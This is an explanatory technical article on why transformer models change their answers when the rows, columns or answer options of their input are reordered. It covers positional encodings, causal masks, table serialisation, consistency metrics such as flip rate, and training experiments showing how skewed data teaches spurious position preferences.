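# Order sensitivity in transformer models: how position information creates spurious biases and breaks permutation consistency

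## When should the order of a model's input make no difference?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Order sensitivity is any change in the output that comes only from rearranging that input. Such a change is desirable for a sentence, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" report different events. But the order of customer records in a table, or of the options under an exam question, is usually an accident of storage or layout. If a model gives different answers for two orders of the same records, at least one answer is wrong.

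*TABLEFORMER* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with only two records, one song of 5:02 and another of 5:00. Asked for the longest length, TAPAS, a transformer pretrained on tables and text, answered 5:00. When the first row was moved to the end of the table, it answered 5:02.

According to *The Power of Order* (2026), a table's data rows and columns can be reordered without changing its meaning, as long as the header row stays on top. Each row must move as a whole and each column with its header, since sorting one column on its own would pair songs with the wrong lengths. Under these rules, a table with ten data rows and five columns has 10! × 5!, or about 435 million, equivalent layouts.

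Whether row order should matter depends on the question as well as the table. "Who is the first listed player", an example from *Beyond Linearization* (2026), has no answer once the rows have moved. Such questions are rare in the usual benchmarks, at around 1% on average according to *The Power of Order*. Yang and colleagues found four among 1,800 questions from SQA, a benchmark of linked questions about Wikipedia tables, but the true number could be higher because they read only the 125 questions that their order-blind model newly got wrong. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) excludes questions that refer to row positions before any shuffling.

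Other kinds of input also need to be checked for content that depends on order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, sampled 1,140 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and found 78 with an option like "all of the above", which makes little sense at the top of a list. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, discarded 52 of 70 questions from one multi-image benchmark because the wording referred to an image's position.

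The order of a ranking matters only if nothing else in the input records it. The rows of a league table can appear in any order if the table has a points column, because the points already give the ranking. But a list of finishers with no column for place or time records the result only in its order, so shuffling the list loses the result.

### Attention is a weighted average

Tokens exchange information only in the transformer's attention layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score, zᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one: aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ). The layer's output for token i is the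 weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

That formula does not depend on a token's position. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* that addition is commutative, so the order of the terms does not affect the sum.

Suppose one query attends to three tokens with unnormalised weights, the exp(z) terms, of 1, 2 and 1 and scalar values of 4, 8 and 0. The output is (1×4 + 2×8 + 1×0)/4 = 5. It is still 5 if the tokens are listed in any other order and each keeps its own weight.

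Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to the first token's score doubles its weight. The output for the order 4, 8, 0 is then (2×4 + 2×8 + 1×0)/5 = 4.8, while the output for the order 0, 8, 4 is (2×0 + 2×8 + 1×4)/5 = 4.0. If a later layer has a threshold at 4.5, the same three tokens lead to different answers depending on their order.

### Invariance and equivariance

*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) gave the two definitions that most later work uses. Let P be a permutation, an operation that reorders the items of a list x. A function f is permutation invariant if f(Px) = f(x). For example, the average of a class's exam marks is the same whatever order the marks are in. A function f is permutation equivariant if f(Px) = Pf(x). For example, if f converts each mark to a percentage, reordering the marks reorders the percentages in the same way.

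Self-attention without position information is equivariant. If the tokens are the rows of a matrix X, and A and V are the attention weights and values, the output is AV. Reordering the input to PX, where P is a permutation matrix, changes the values to PV. It also reorders the rows and columns of the score matrix, and since the softmax works row by row, the weights become PAPᵀ. The new output is PAPᵀPV. Because PᵀP is the identity, this equals P(AV), the old output in the new order.

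Zaheer and colleagues also note that a stack of equivariant layers is equivariant. Adding an invariant function, such as a sum, on top makes the whole network invariant. They proved that this design can represent every invariant function on sets of items from a countable universe, because each one has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), where φ transforms each item separately and ρ transforms the sum of the results. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, treats this design as the pioneering work of its field.

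*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) extends the argument to language models. A language model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token in the prompt. Reordering a set of records earlier in the prompt does not move that token, so if every layer is equivariant to the reordering, the prediction cannot change.

### How order gets back in

A transformer built only from such layers would treat every sentence as a bag of words. Designers therefore add position information, often including row and column numbers in models built for tables.

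The original transformer and GPT-2 use absolute positional encodings. Each position in the sequence has its own vector, which the model adds to the embedding of the token at that position. The token "5:02" therefore enters the first layer as a different vector at position 7 than at position 20, with a different query, key and value. Moving a row can thus change both the attention weights and the value vectors they average.

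Most recent language models, including Llama 3, use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys and leaves the embeddings unchanged. In the simplest case, where vectors have two numbers, the model rotates the query at position i by an angle iθ and the key at position j by jθ. Their dot product depends on the angle between them, so position affects it only through the distance i − j. (RoPE splits longer vectors into pairs, each with its own θ.) Shifting the whole prompt by ten places therefore leaves the attention scores unchanged, but swapping two rows of a table changes them because it changes each row's distance from the question and from the other rows.

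Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This prevents the model from looking ahead while it learns to predict each next token. As a matrix, the mask is triangular, with a 1 in row i and column j wherever j ≤ i and a 0 elsewhere. The mask carries information about order even when the model has no positional encoding. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the mask is enough to reconstruct the input order completely.

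The three tokens from before show how this happens, assuming every token gives them the same relative weights. Under the mask, the last token still takes a weighted average of all three and gets 5 in either order. The middle token, whose value is 8, averages only itself and the token before it. After a 4 it gets (1×4 + 2×8)/3, about 6.7, and after a 0 it gets (1×0 + 2×8)/3, about 5.3. The next layer starts from these different values, so the last token's output can differ from that layer on. Removing the positional encodings is therefore not enough to make such a model insensitive to order.

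### Measuring the effect

Permutation consistency is the degree to which a model's answers stay the same when its input is reordered without changing the meaning. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

The simplest measure of order sensitivity is the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy in the original order minus the accuracy after reordering. It can miss changes to individual answers because gains and losses cancel out. If a model answers 100 questions before and after a shuffle, and 8 answers change from right to wrong while 8 others change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 16 answers have changed.

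Yang and colleagues' variation percentage (VP) is the number of answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct, divided by the number of questions. In this example, it is 16%. They call it a lower bound because it doesn't count cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another. VP counts every change only on a true-or-false task, where each question has just one wrong answer.

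The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen answer changes at all. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that show how much the measures differ. Song, Zheng and colleagues asked a range of models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the options reversed. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over the given options instead of text, and AutoTrust-JEV-9B is one of several attempts to reproduce it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

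| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to other wrong | Accuracy change (points) | VP | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 56 | 62 | 52 | +0.4 | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 113 | 120 | 176 | +0.4 | 13.7% | 24.1% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-9B | 167 | 170 | 377 | +0.2 | 19.8% | 42.0% |

All three models look unaffected when judged by accuracy alone. But the last has four times the flip rate of the first, and VP misses more than half of the last model's changes.

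Flip rates should be calculated from the content of the chosen option, not its letter. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a small decision model called Laya that chose option A in both orders of one question. Option A was "poor people" the first time and "rich people" the second, so the model's answer flipped even though the letter stayed the same.

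The flip rate also depends on how many orderings are tried. Paruchuri and colleagues try six and count a question as flipped if any two answers differ, so adding orderings can raise the rate but never lower it. Hanna and Feng try one ordering for each option, usually four. High accuracy limits the flip rate, because a question that flips must be wrong under at least one of the K orderings. The rate therefore cannot exceed K(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy. With four orderings and 95% accuracy, this cap is 20%, so a low flip rate on an easy benchmark may be due in large part to the easy questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rescales flip rates by this cap.

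Adversarial-order accuracy, the strictest measure, counts a question as solved only if the model answers correctly under every ordering tested. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy averaged over all orders of the options was 55.2%, but its adversarial-order accuracy was 23.7%. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a wrong answer under any one of them makes the question count as unsolved, so adversarial-order accuracy measures worst-case performance and is a poor guide to typical performance.

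Position bias, a systematic preference for certain positions, needs a separate measure. Hanna and Feng calculate how often a model finds the correct answer when it is at A, at B and so on, then take the standard deviation of those recall rates. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model still changed its answer on about half the questions, even though its recall had become nearly equal across positions.

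All of these figures need a control that repeats the same order. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software usually samples each token from the model's probabilities. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the random selection of benchmark questions. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but this does not fully remove prediction noise because a provider's servers may not be deterministic.

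Paruchuri and colleagues therefore send the original order six times and subtract the flip rate of these repeats from the flip rate under six orderings. On questions about sets of medical images, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 3% under repetition and 10% under reordering, and Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 10% and 14%. The difference estimates the effect of order across the whole set of questions, but it can't be used to tell which individual flips the order caused.

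The control matters much more for some models than for others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran their tests with the questions in a different sequence, the noisiest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, changed at most 4.2% of its choices, far fewer than the 38% to 73%, depending on the topic, that changed when two options were swapped. Song and colleagues found much more noise in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which changed its answer on 51.1% of questions over eight different orderings and on 46.3% over eight identical requests. Without the identical requests, one would have attributed the whole 51.1% to order.

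## How does turning a table into a sequence give it an order?

Before a transformer can read a table, software has to write out the cells as one sequence of tokens, a step called serialisation or linearisation. The usual method writes the column headers first, then the records row by row. This gives an order to records that previously only shared a grid, and the model receives that order along with the data.

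TAPAS, the model that got the song lengths wrong, is a useful case, though an old one, because it gives each kind of position information its own number, or position id. *TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) builds the model on BERT, a text model with no causal mask, so it gets information about order only from these ids.

### What goes into TAPAS

The input to TAPAS is the question, a separator, and then the table's cells, row by row. There is no separator between cells or between rows, so the words alone don't show where one cell ends and the next begins. *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training* (2020) describes a successor that keeps this layout.

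For each token, TAPAS looks up six learned vectors and adds them together:

x = token + global position + segment + column + row + rank

| Vector | What its id records | Can change when rows move | Can change when columns move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The word or piece of a word | No | No |
| Global position | The place in the whole sequence | Yes | Yes |
| Segment | 0 for the question, 1 for the table | No | No |
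| Column | The column number, or 0 in the question | No | Yes |
| Row | The row number, or 0 in the question and header | Yes | No |
| Rank | The place of a number or date among the sorted values of its column | No | No |

Rank ids depend on a cell's value, not its position. The smallest number in a column gets rank 1 and the next smallest gets rank 2, wherever their rows appear. Cells that the software cannot compare get 0. Herzig and colleagues added these ids to help with questions about the largest or smallest value. In conversations, a seventh vector marks the cells that formed the answer to the previous question, and this mark also stays with a cell when the table is reordered.

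### Moving one song

The two songs in Yang and colleagues' table are "Screwed Up", at 5:02, and "Ghetto Queen", at 5:00. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the question "Of all song lengths, which one is the longest?" and its two markers take global positions 0 to 12. The headers, Title and Length, take 13 and 14. Treating each cell as a single token, these are the ids before and after the first row moves to the end:

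| Cell | Column id | Row id before | Row id after | Global id before | Global id after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwed Up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 5:02 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Ghetto Queen | 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 15 |
| 5:00 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 16 |

If the software can read the lengths as numbers or dates, 5:02 has rank 2 and 5:00 has rank 1. If it can't, both have rank 0. The move doesn't change the ranks in either case.

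If G denotes the global-position vectors and R the row vectors, the move changes the input for 5:02 by G(18) − G(16) + R(2) − R(1). Its token, column, segment and rank vectors stay the same. 5:02 now has the row, column and global ids that 5:00 had before the move.

TAPAS answered 5:00 and then 5:02, both times taking the value from row 2, at global position 18. The second answer is correct, but the model may have reached it only because the longer song was now in the later row. Yang and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the training data towards values near the end of a table, although one small table isn't enough to establish that.

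In TAPAS, position can affect the answer directly because the model selects cells instead of generating text. A linear layer turns each token's final vector into a score, and a cell's score is the average over its tokens. If the row or global id still affects those final vectors, it can raise or lower the cell's score.

### Deleting the row and column ids is not enough

If TAPAS had no row or column ids and each cell were one token, the model could still work out both from the global id. In the original song table, 5:02 is at position 16, three places after the start of the table at 13. Dividing 3 by the number of columns, 2, gives 1 with a remainder of 1. The header is row 0, so the quotient gives row 1 and the remainder gives the second column. After the move, the same calculation gives row 2. Real cells vary in length, so the model has no exact formula, but it can learn to use global ids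 as an approximate guide.

Yang and colleagues removed TAPAS's ids one kind at a time and measured accuracy on SQA's development questions. Accuracy was 57.6% with all three kinds, 47.4% without row ids, and 46.4% without row or column ids. They then replaced the global ids with per-cell ids, which restart at the beginning of each cell, and accuracy fell to 29.1%. That last drop suggests that the global ids had been supplying much of the table's structure. Per-cell ids hide the order of the cells, but without row and column ids they also hide which cells belong together. The input still contains "Screwed Up", "Ghetto Queen", 5:02 and 5:00, but it doesn't show which length goes with which song.

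Many table models have no row or column ids. *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022) lists TaBERT, GraPPa and TAPEX as models that use global positions on the flattened table. TAPEX also writes a numbered marker at the start of each row, so the row number is part of the input text.

### Tables in a prompt

Current language models usually receive a table as ordinary text inside the prompt, which *The Power of Order* calls the dominant approach. In Markdown, the song table looks like this:

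```
| Title | Length |
|---|---|
| Screwed Up | 5:02 |
| Ghetto Queen | 5:00 |
```

CSV separates cells with commas and rows with line breaks. HTML puts tags around every row and cell. JSON usually repeats the column name beside each value, as in `{"Title": "Screwed Up", "Length": "5:02"}`.

None of these formats gives the model separate row and column ids, but a model can infer them from the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined the internal features of a language model as it processed 20 synthetic Markdown tables. Some features were active on the separators of particular rows and others on the separators of particular columns, so they served, in effect, as row and column ids.

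The model also has to connect each value with its header. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) traced attention in Llama-3.1-8B for the question "which nation won the most gold medals?" The early layers attended broadly to the table, but by layer 14 attention had concentrated on the cell "China" and the column header "Gold".

When a table is written out row by row, a cell can be far from its column header. Suppose a table has C columns and every cell takes t tokens, including its separator. A cell in data row i comes i × C × t tokens after its header, whichever column it is in. With five columns and four tokens per cell, the distance is 20 tokens in the first row and 200 in the tenth, while the next cell in the same row is only four tokens away. Markdown's line of dashes adds a few more tokens between a cell and its header.

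Real tables can be much larger. The tables in *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 28,000 questions, average 2,659 rows and 11 columns. In a table of that size, again with four tokens per cell, the last row is about 117,000 tokens from the header.

Moving a row changes the distance between its values and their column headers in the sequence. In the two-column song table, moving 5:02 down one row puts it four cells after "Length" instead of two. Under RoPE, this can change the attention score between the two cells.

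*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found that embedding models that compress a whole table into one vector for search favoured content in the top rows over the same content further down. The top rows may have more influence because they are near the header or because they are near the start of the text.

### Distance is only part of the difficulty

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested how table layout affects a simple lookup. Each question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row. Three small models, two from the Qwen family and Phi-3.5 Mini, read synthetic tables of 256 cells in two layouts. One listed the cells row by row, and the other listed them column by column, with each header directly before its values.

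On tall tables, with 64 rows and 4 columns, the row-by-row layout scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher than the column-by-column layout. On wide tables, with 4 rows and 64 columns, the column-by-column layout scored 35 to 59 points higher. The type of mistake also depended on the layout. With wide tables laid out row by row, Qwen Coder's answer came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. With tall tables laid out column by column, its answer came from the correct column 77% of the time and from the correct row 7% of the time.

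Distance from the header alone can't explain this. In a further test with the row-by-row layout, each doubling of the number of rows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.80, while each doubling of the number of columns multiplied them by 0.41. Either change doubles the distance between the header and the last row. But extra columns, unlike extra rows, also make it harder to match a value with its header, such as the 37th value in a row with the 37th header.

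Larger models have shown the same asymmetry. Xing and colleagues planted a fact in one cell of a large table and asked models such as GPT-4o to retrieve it. Accuracy was 81% with 50 rows and 5 columns, but 43% with 5 rows and 50 columns. Models that reason before answering do much better. Across the whole task, GPT-5 scored 92%, while GPT-5-Chat, which does not reason first, scored 55%.

However, wide tables don't always cause trouble. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model located one column among up to 60 in CSV text and copied it almost perfectly. The model had more help than in Ma and colleagues' lookup task, because the labelled examples in the prompt also contained the column to copy.

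RoPE may partly explain why matching values to headers is hard. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that RoPE suits retrieval from a fixed distance better than retrieval from a distance that varies with input length. Matching values to headers requires the second kind, since each row is at a different distance from the header.

Wen and colleagues' alternative, 2D-RoPE, uses line breaks to give each token a row id and a column id, so a token directly above another has the same relative position however long the lines are. They developed the method for copying text, and one-layer models that used it copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in their training data. It would fit tables less well because its column id counts tokens rather than cells, so one long song title would push the rest of its row out of alignment with the other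 rows.

JSON avoids the long distance to the header by repeating each column name next to its value. Xing and colleagues found that this helped GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, especially with long tables. The format mattered less for reasoning models, although HTML still did worse than the other formats. But JSON still has to list the records, and the fields within each record, in some order.

### Moving a row and moving a column

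Writing a table row by row also puts cells from different records next to each other. In the song table, 5:02 comes right before "Ghetto Queen", the title of the other song, and is as close to it as to its own title. In a five-column table, the last cell of a record is four cells away from the first cell of its own record but only one away from the first cell of the next. Markdown and CSV mark the boundary between records with a line break, while TAPAS marks it only with its ids. Reordering the rows changes which cells are adjacent at these boundaries, even though the records stay the same.

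Apart from those boundaries, moving a row keeps the cells within each record in the same order and at the same distances from one another. Under a causal mask, each cell can still attend to the same earlier cells in its row. The move does change the record's distance from the header, the question and the other rows. With a causal mask, the move also changes which other records the row can attend to, since a row that moves from first to last can now attend to all the rows it has passed.

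Moving a column reorders the cells in every line, including the header. For example, if the first column of a four-column table moves to the end, every row changes from A, B, C, D to B, C, D, A. The distance between A and B grows from one cell to three, and the distance between A and D shrinks from three cells to one.

The causal mask makes this more disruptive. Before the move, B, C and D could attend to A, but now only A can attend to them. If A is the name of a song, the model now processes the song's length and other details before its name.

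If a table is serialized row by row and all cells have the same length, moving a column does not change any cell's distance from its header. A cell in row i stays i × C × t tokens away, where C is the number of columns and t is the number of tokens per cell. Moving a row does change this distance. Yet Xing and colleagues found that shuffling columns lowered accuracy more than shuffling rows, which suggests that the order of cells within each record matters more than their distance from the header.

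Ma and colleagues found a similar effect outside tables. They gave Qwen Coder a list of labelled values and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's values were together and 11% when the same records were listed with the groups fully interleaved.

### Putting row and column numbers back

Since language models have trouble recovering the grid from text, one response is to give them row and column numbers again. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TableLoRA*, did this with an extension of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them. TableLoRA adds a third term:

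h = W₀x + BAx + B_tab(E_row(r) + E_col(c))

Here x is the input to a weight matrix and h is the output. The token's row number r and column number c each select a short learned vector, and the matrix B_tab expands their sum to the size of h. Tokens outside the table have r = c = 0. TAPAS adds its row and column vectors only once, at the input, whereas TableLoRA adds new ones at every layer. TableLoRA also puts special markers at the start of the table and of each row and cell.

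On HiTab, a set of questions about tables with nested headers, Llama 2 reached 48.9% accuracy with TableLoRA, compared with 43.0% with ordinary LoRA. Llama 3 improved less, from 57.1% to 58.6%. Most of Llama 2's gain came from the row and column numbers. When He and colleagues removed them and kept the markers, accuracy fell to 44.1%. How the numbers enter the model also matters. Writing them into the prompt as text gave 31.1%, and adding them once at the input gave 39.0%, both worse than ordinary LoRA.

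HiTab is a favourable case for row numbers because its row order can be meaningful. In one of its tables, the label "15 to 24 years" applies to the rows directly below it. Moving one of those rows elsewhere would change which age group it describes. Some of TableLoRA's gain may therefore come from order that the model should use.

In an ordinary table of records, the only useful thing a row id shows is whether two cells are in the same row. "Screwed Up" and 5:02 belong together whether both have row id 1 or both have row id 2. But TAPAS and TableLoRA learn a separate vector for each row number, so the model also receives the number itself, which can lead it to treat row 2 differently from row 1.

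Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2025), in *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering*, measured how much accuracy depends on such ids. They trained versions of BART, a text model that reads the whole input before it writes an answer, on WikiSQL, a set of simple questions about tables. Accuracy was 22.7% with per-cell ids alone, 70.6% with global ids alone, and 77.4% with global, row and column ids.

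Mouravieff and colleagues conclude that table models need some form of absolute position. Part of their evidence comes from synthetic queries for the first one, two or three entries of a column, where order does matter. On WikiSQL, however, a version with no absolute positions in the table reached 79.6% accuracy, higher than a version with all three kinds of id and no mask. The more accurate version had only per-cell ids and a mask that restricted each cell's attention to the question and to cells in the same row or column. The mask indicated which cells belonged together without numbering the rows or columns.

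## Why does training teach a model to rely on an order that means nothing?

Position ids let a model treat row 2 differently from row 1, but whether it does so depends largely on its training. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more probable, and any feature that helps predict those answers can serve this purpose. If correct answers appear in late rows more often than in early ones, a late position is such a feature. It is a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on what the answer should be.

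### A cue that works until the rows move

Suppose a model has to choose between two rows, A and B, and their content favours A by 1.2 to 1. In the training data, the later row is correct twice as often as the earlier one. If content and position are independent evidence, their odds multiply. If A comes first, the odds for A are 1.2 × ½ = 0.6, so B is the better choice. If A comes second, they are 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so A is the better choice.

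These counts for 330 training questions match those odds:

| Order of the rows | A is correct | B is correct | Odds for A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | B |
| A last | 120 | 50 | 2.4 | A |

A model that uses position chooses the later row in both cases and gets 220 questions right (66.7%), while one that ignores position always chooses A and gets 180 right (54.5%). No rule based on the same information can get more than 220 right. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is also lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so training pushes the model towards using position.

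Now suppose someone shuffles the rows, so that the correct row is equally likely to be first or last. A is still correct 180 times, 90 in each position, and B is correct 150 times, 75 in each position. The model that ignores position still gets 54.5% of the questions right. The model that uses position still chooses the later row, but now gets only 165 right, or 50%. It also changes its answer to every one of these questions when the two rows swap places.

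A cue of this strength can change the answer only when the content evidence is weak, with odds between ½ and 2. If the content favoured A by 10 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 or 20, depending on the order, and the model would choose A either way.

This may be one reason reasoning before answering makes models less sensitive to position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct option of every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 5.1 points when prompted to think step by step.

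### Experiments that move the answers

Researchers can test whether training data cause a position preference by changing where the answers are in the data and keeping the rest of the training the same. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, did this with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on the 28,263 questions, out of 87,599, whose answers were in the first sentence, and another copy on the same number of randomly chosen questions. On the ordinary development questions, the first-sentence model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 37.5%, compared with 85.1% for the other copy.

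Nearly all of the drop in the model's score came from questions whose answers were outside the first sentence. The model scored 85.8% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1% when it was elsewhere. XLNet, which encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions, scored only 45.3% overall after the same training.

Ko and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing the training passages. Shuffling the sentences in each passage raised BERT's score to 81.9%. Cutting each passage down to its first sentence raised it to 81.2%, although every answer was still in the first sentence. Cutting the passages probably helped because the model no longer had later sentences to rule out, so an early position was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

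Their most successful remedy for the uncut passages was to account for the position cue separately during training. They combined the model's probability p for each place in the passage with a position score b:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g·b)

For the first-sentence data, b is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, and g is a weight the model learns to set for each question. Training uses the combined probability p̂. Since b already accounts for the answer's position, the model gains little from also learning it in p. At test time, Ko and colleagues used p alone, and BERT reached 81.6%.

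The weight g was crucial. With g fixed at 1, BERT reached only 42.2%, because the formula then multiplies the odds of first-sentence words by e, or about 2.7, which is far too little for a cue that is always right. A weight of 7.42, the average learned value, multiplies the odds by nearly 1,700.

These results come from an extreme case where every answer was in the same place. About a third of the answers in the full SQuAD training set are in the first sentence, and BERT trained on that set scored almost the same on first-sentence answers (88.7%) as on the rest (88.6%). But a preference can also appear when answers are more spread out. *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain* (2022) split training questions at the median answer position, and models trained on either half did much better on answers in that half's range of positions.

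In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) ran a broader experiment on dense retrievers, which turn each document into a vector for search. They trained eight pretrained models on four sets of about 41,000 queries each. The relevant text was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. In the fourth, it was spread evenly. All eight models came to favour whichever position their training data favoured.

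For example, Qwen3-0.6B's ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended on both its training and the location of the answer:

| Position of relevant text in training | Score for answers in the first 100 characters | Score for answers after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Text at the start of an article may also differ in content from text at the end. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Yu and colleagues moved the same relevant segment to different places in a document. The average score for ModernBERT trained on beginnings varied by up to 37.7 points between conditions, mostly because of position, compared with 0.7 points for the copy trained on evenly spread text.

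Training BERT with its position vectors set to zero nearly eliminated its preference for early or late text, even though the training data were as skewed as before. The model could still retrieve documents. BERT therefore needed both skewed data and position information to learn the preference. A decoder-only model with no positional encoding still learned it, probably because it had other sources of position information, including its causal mask.

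The type of position information also limits which positions a model can learn to favour. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small networks on lists of eight labelled items in which the relevant item was always first or last. Networks with RoPE or absolute positional encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning.

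A model can develop a position preference even when its training data isn't skewed. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Training them to recall only the last few items produced a preference for the end. But when the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models still tended to start from the beginning. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, did not, which suggests that this preference came partly from the architecture.

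### Position ids can matter even when the order stays the same

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) changed the position ids without changing the order of the words. A sentence might have ids 101, 102, 103 and so on instead of 1, 2, 3. The distances between the words stayed the same, so a model that used only relative position would treat both versions alike.

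Models with absolute positional encodings often give different results when the position ids of a sentence are shifted, even though the word order stays the same. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave more than 70% of test sentences their highest probability when they had the usual ids. They also tested OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on six tasks. Shifting the ids lowered accuracy on most of the tasks, and larger models were more affected. Accuracy also fell when they fine-tuned models with one set of ids and tested them with another, which suggests that the models had learned to rely on particular ids.

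A similar shift can happen in TAPAS even when the table doesn't change. The question comes before the table, so each extra word in the question raises the global id of every cell. *SHAPE* (2021) proposed randomly shifting the ids during training so that models depend less on the ids' absolute values.

The test does not apply to relative encodings such as RoPE, because a uniform shift does not affect them. But models that use them can still learn position cues. Qwen3-0.6B and ModernBERT both use RoPE, and both followed the skew in Yu and colleagues' training data.

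A prompt may also give a model a position cue without further training. When Li and colleagues added five solved multiple-choice questions to the prompt, the gap between answer positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap fell slightly for GPT-5.2, from 3.6 to 2.2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed, but they did not vary the letters to test this.

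### How people arrange tables

People rarely put the rows of a table in random order, and often sort medal tables by the number of medals and lists of events by date. In a table sorted by gold medals, "take the first row" and "find the largest number of gold medals" give the same answer. If training checks only the final answer, both methods have the same loss, even though only the second answers the question. In a shuffled table with ten rows and no ties, taking the first row gives the right answer only one time in ten.

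*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reports this shortcut in Neural Programmer, an older network that answers questions by choosing a sequence of table operations. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose operations including "first", which picks the first row. The model got the right answer only because the table was in order of rank.

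Neural Programmer's accuracy fell from 33.5% on the validation set to 23% on altered tables from *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), which used them to expose programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason. One such program subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for the resulting year. People worked out the correct answers for some of the altered tables, and those answers made it possible to rule out 92.1% of these programs. Since the altered tables expose many kinds of faulty reasoning, row order may account for only part of Neural Programmer's drop.

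A model can also learn different position preferences for different questions from sorted tables. If a table lists events from oldest to newest, the model could learn to take the answer to "which was the most recent?" from the last row and the answer to "which was the earliest?" from the first. Averaged over all questions, the model might then show little preference for either end, even though shuffling the rows would change many of its answers.

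By convention, names and dates often come first in a table, and related measurements are often in adjacent columns. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) tested whether column order mattered to Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3-8B that they fine-tuned on tables from the web and GitHub to predict one column from the others. The model receives each record as a series of short sentences, such as "The date is 2015-03-22."

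On 32 randomly chosen tasks, the model was tested with 0, 8, 16 and 32 labelled examples. Accuracy was slightly lower with shuffled columns than with the original order, but the confidence intervals overlapped at all four points. This is weak evidence of an effect, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out, especially since both versions used the same tasks. Comparing the two orders task by task would be a more sensitive test.

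Gardner and colleagues suggest that people had chosen column orders that made prediction slightly easier. For example, a date might come before the other columns, or a stock's high price might be next to its low price. This is a hypothesis, and their experiment does not compare it with other explanations.

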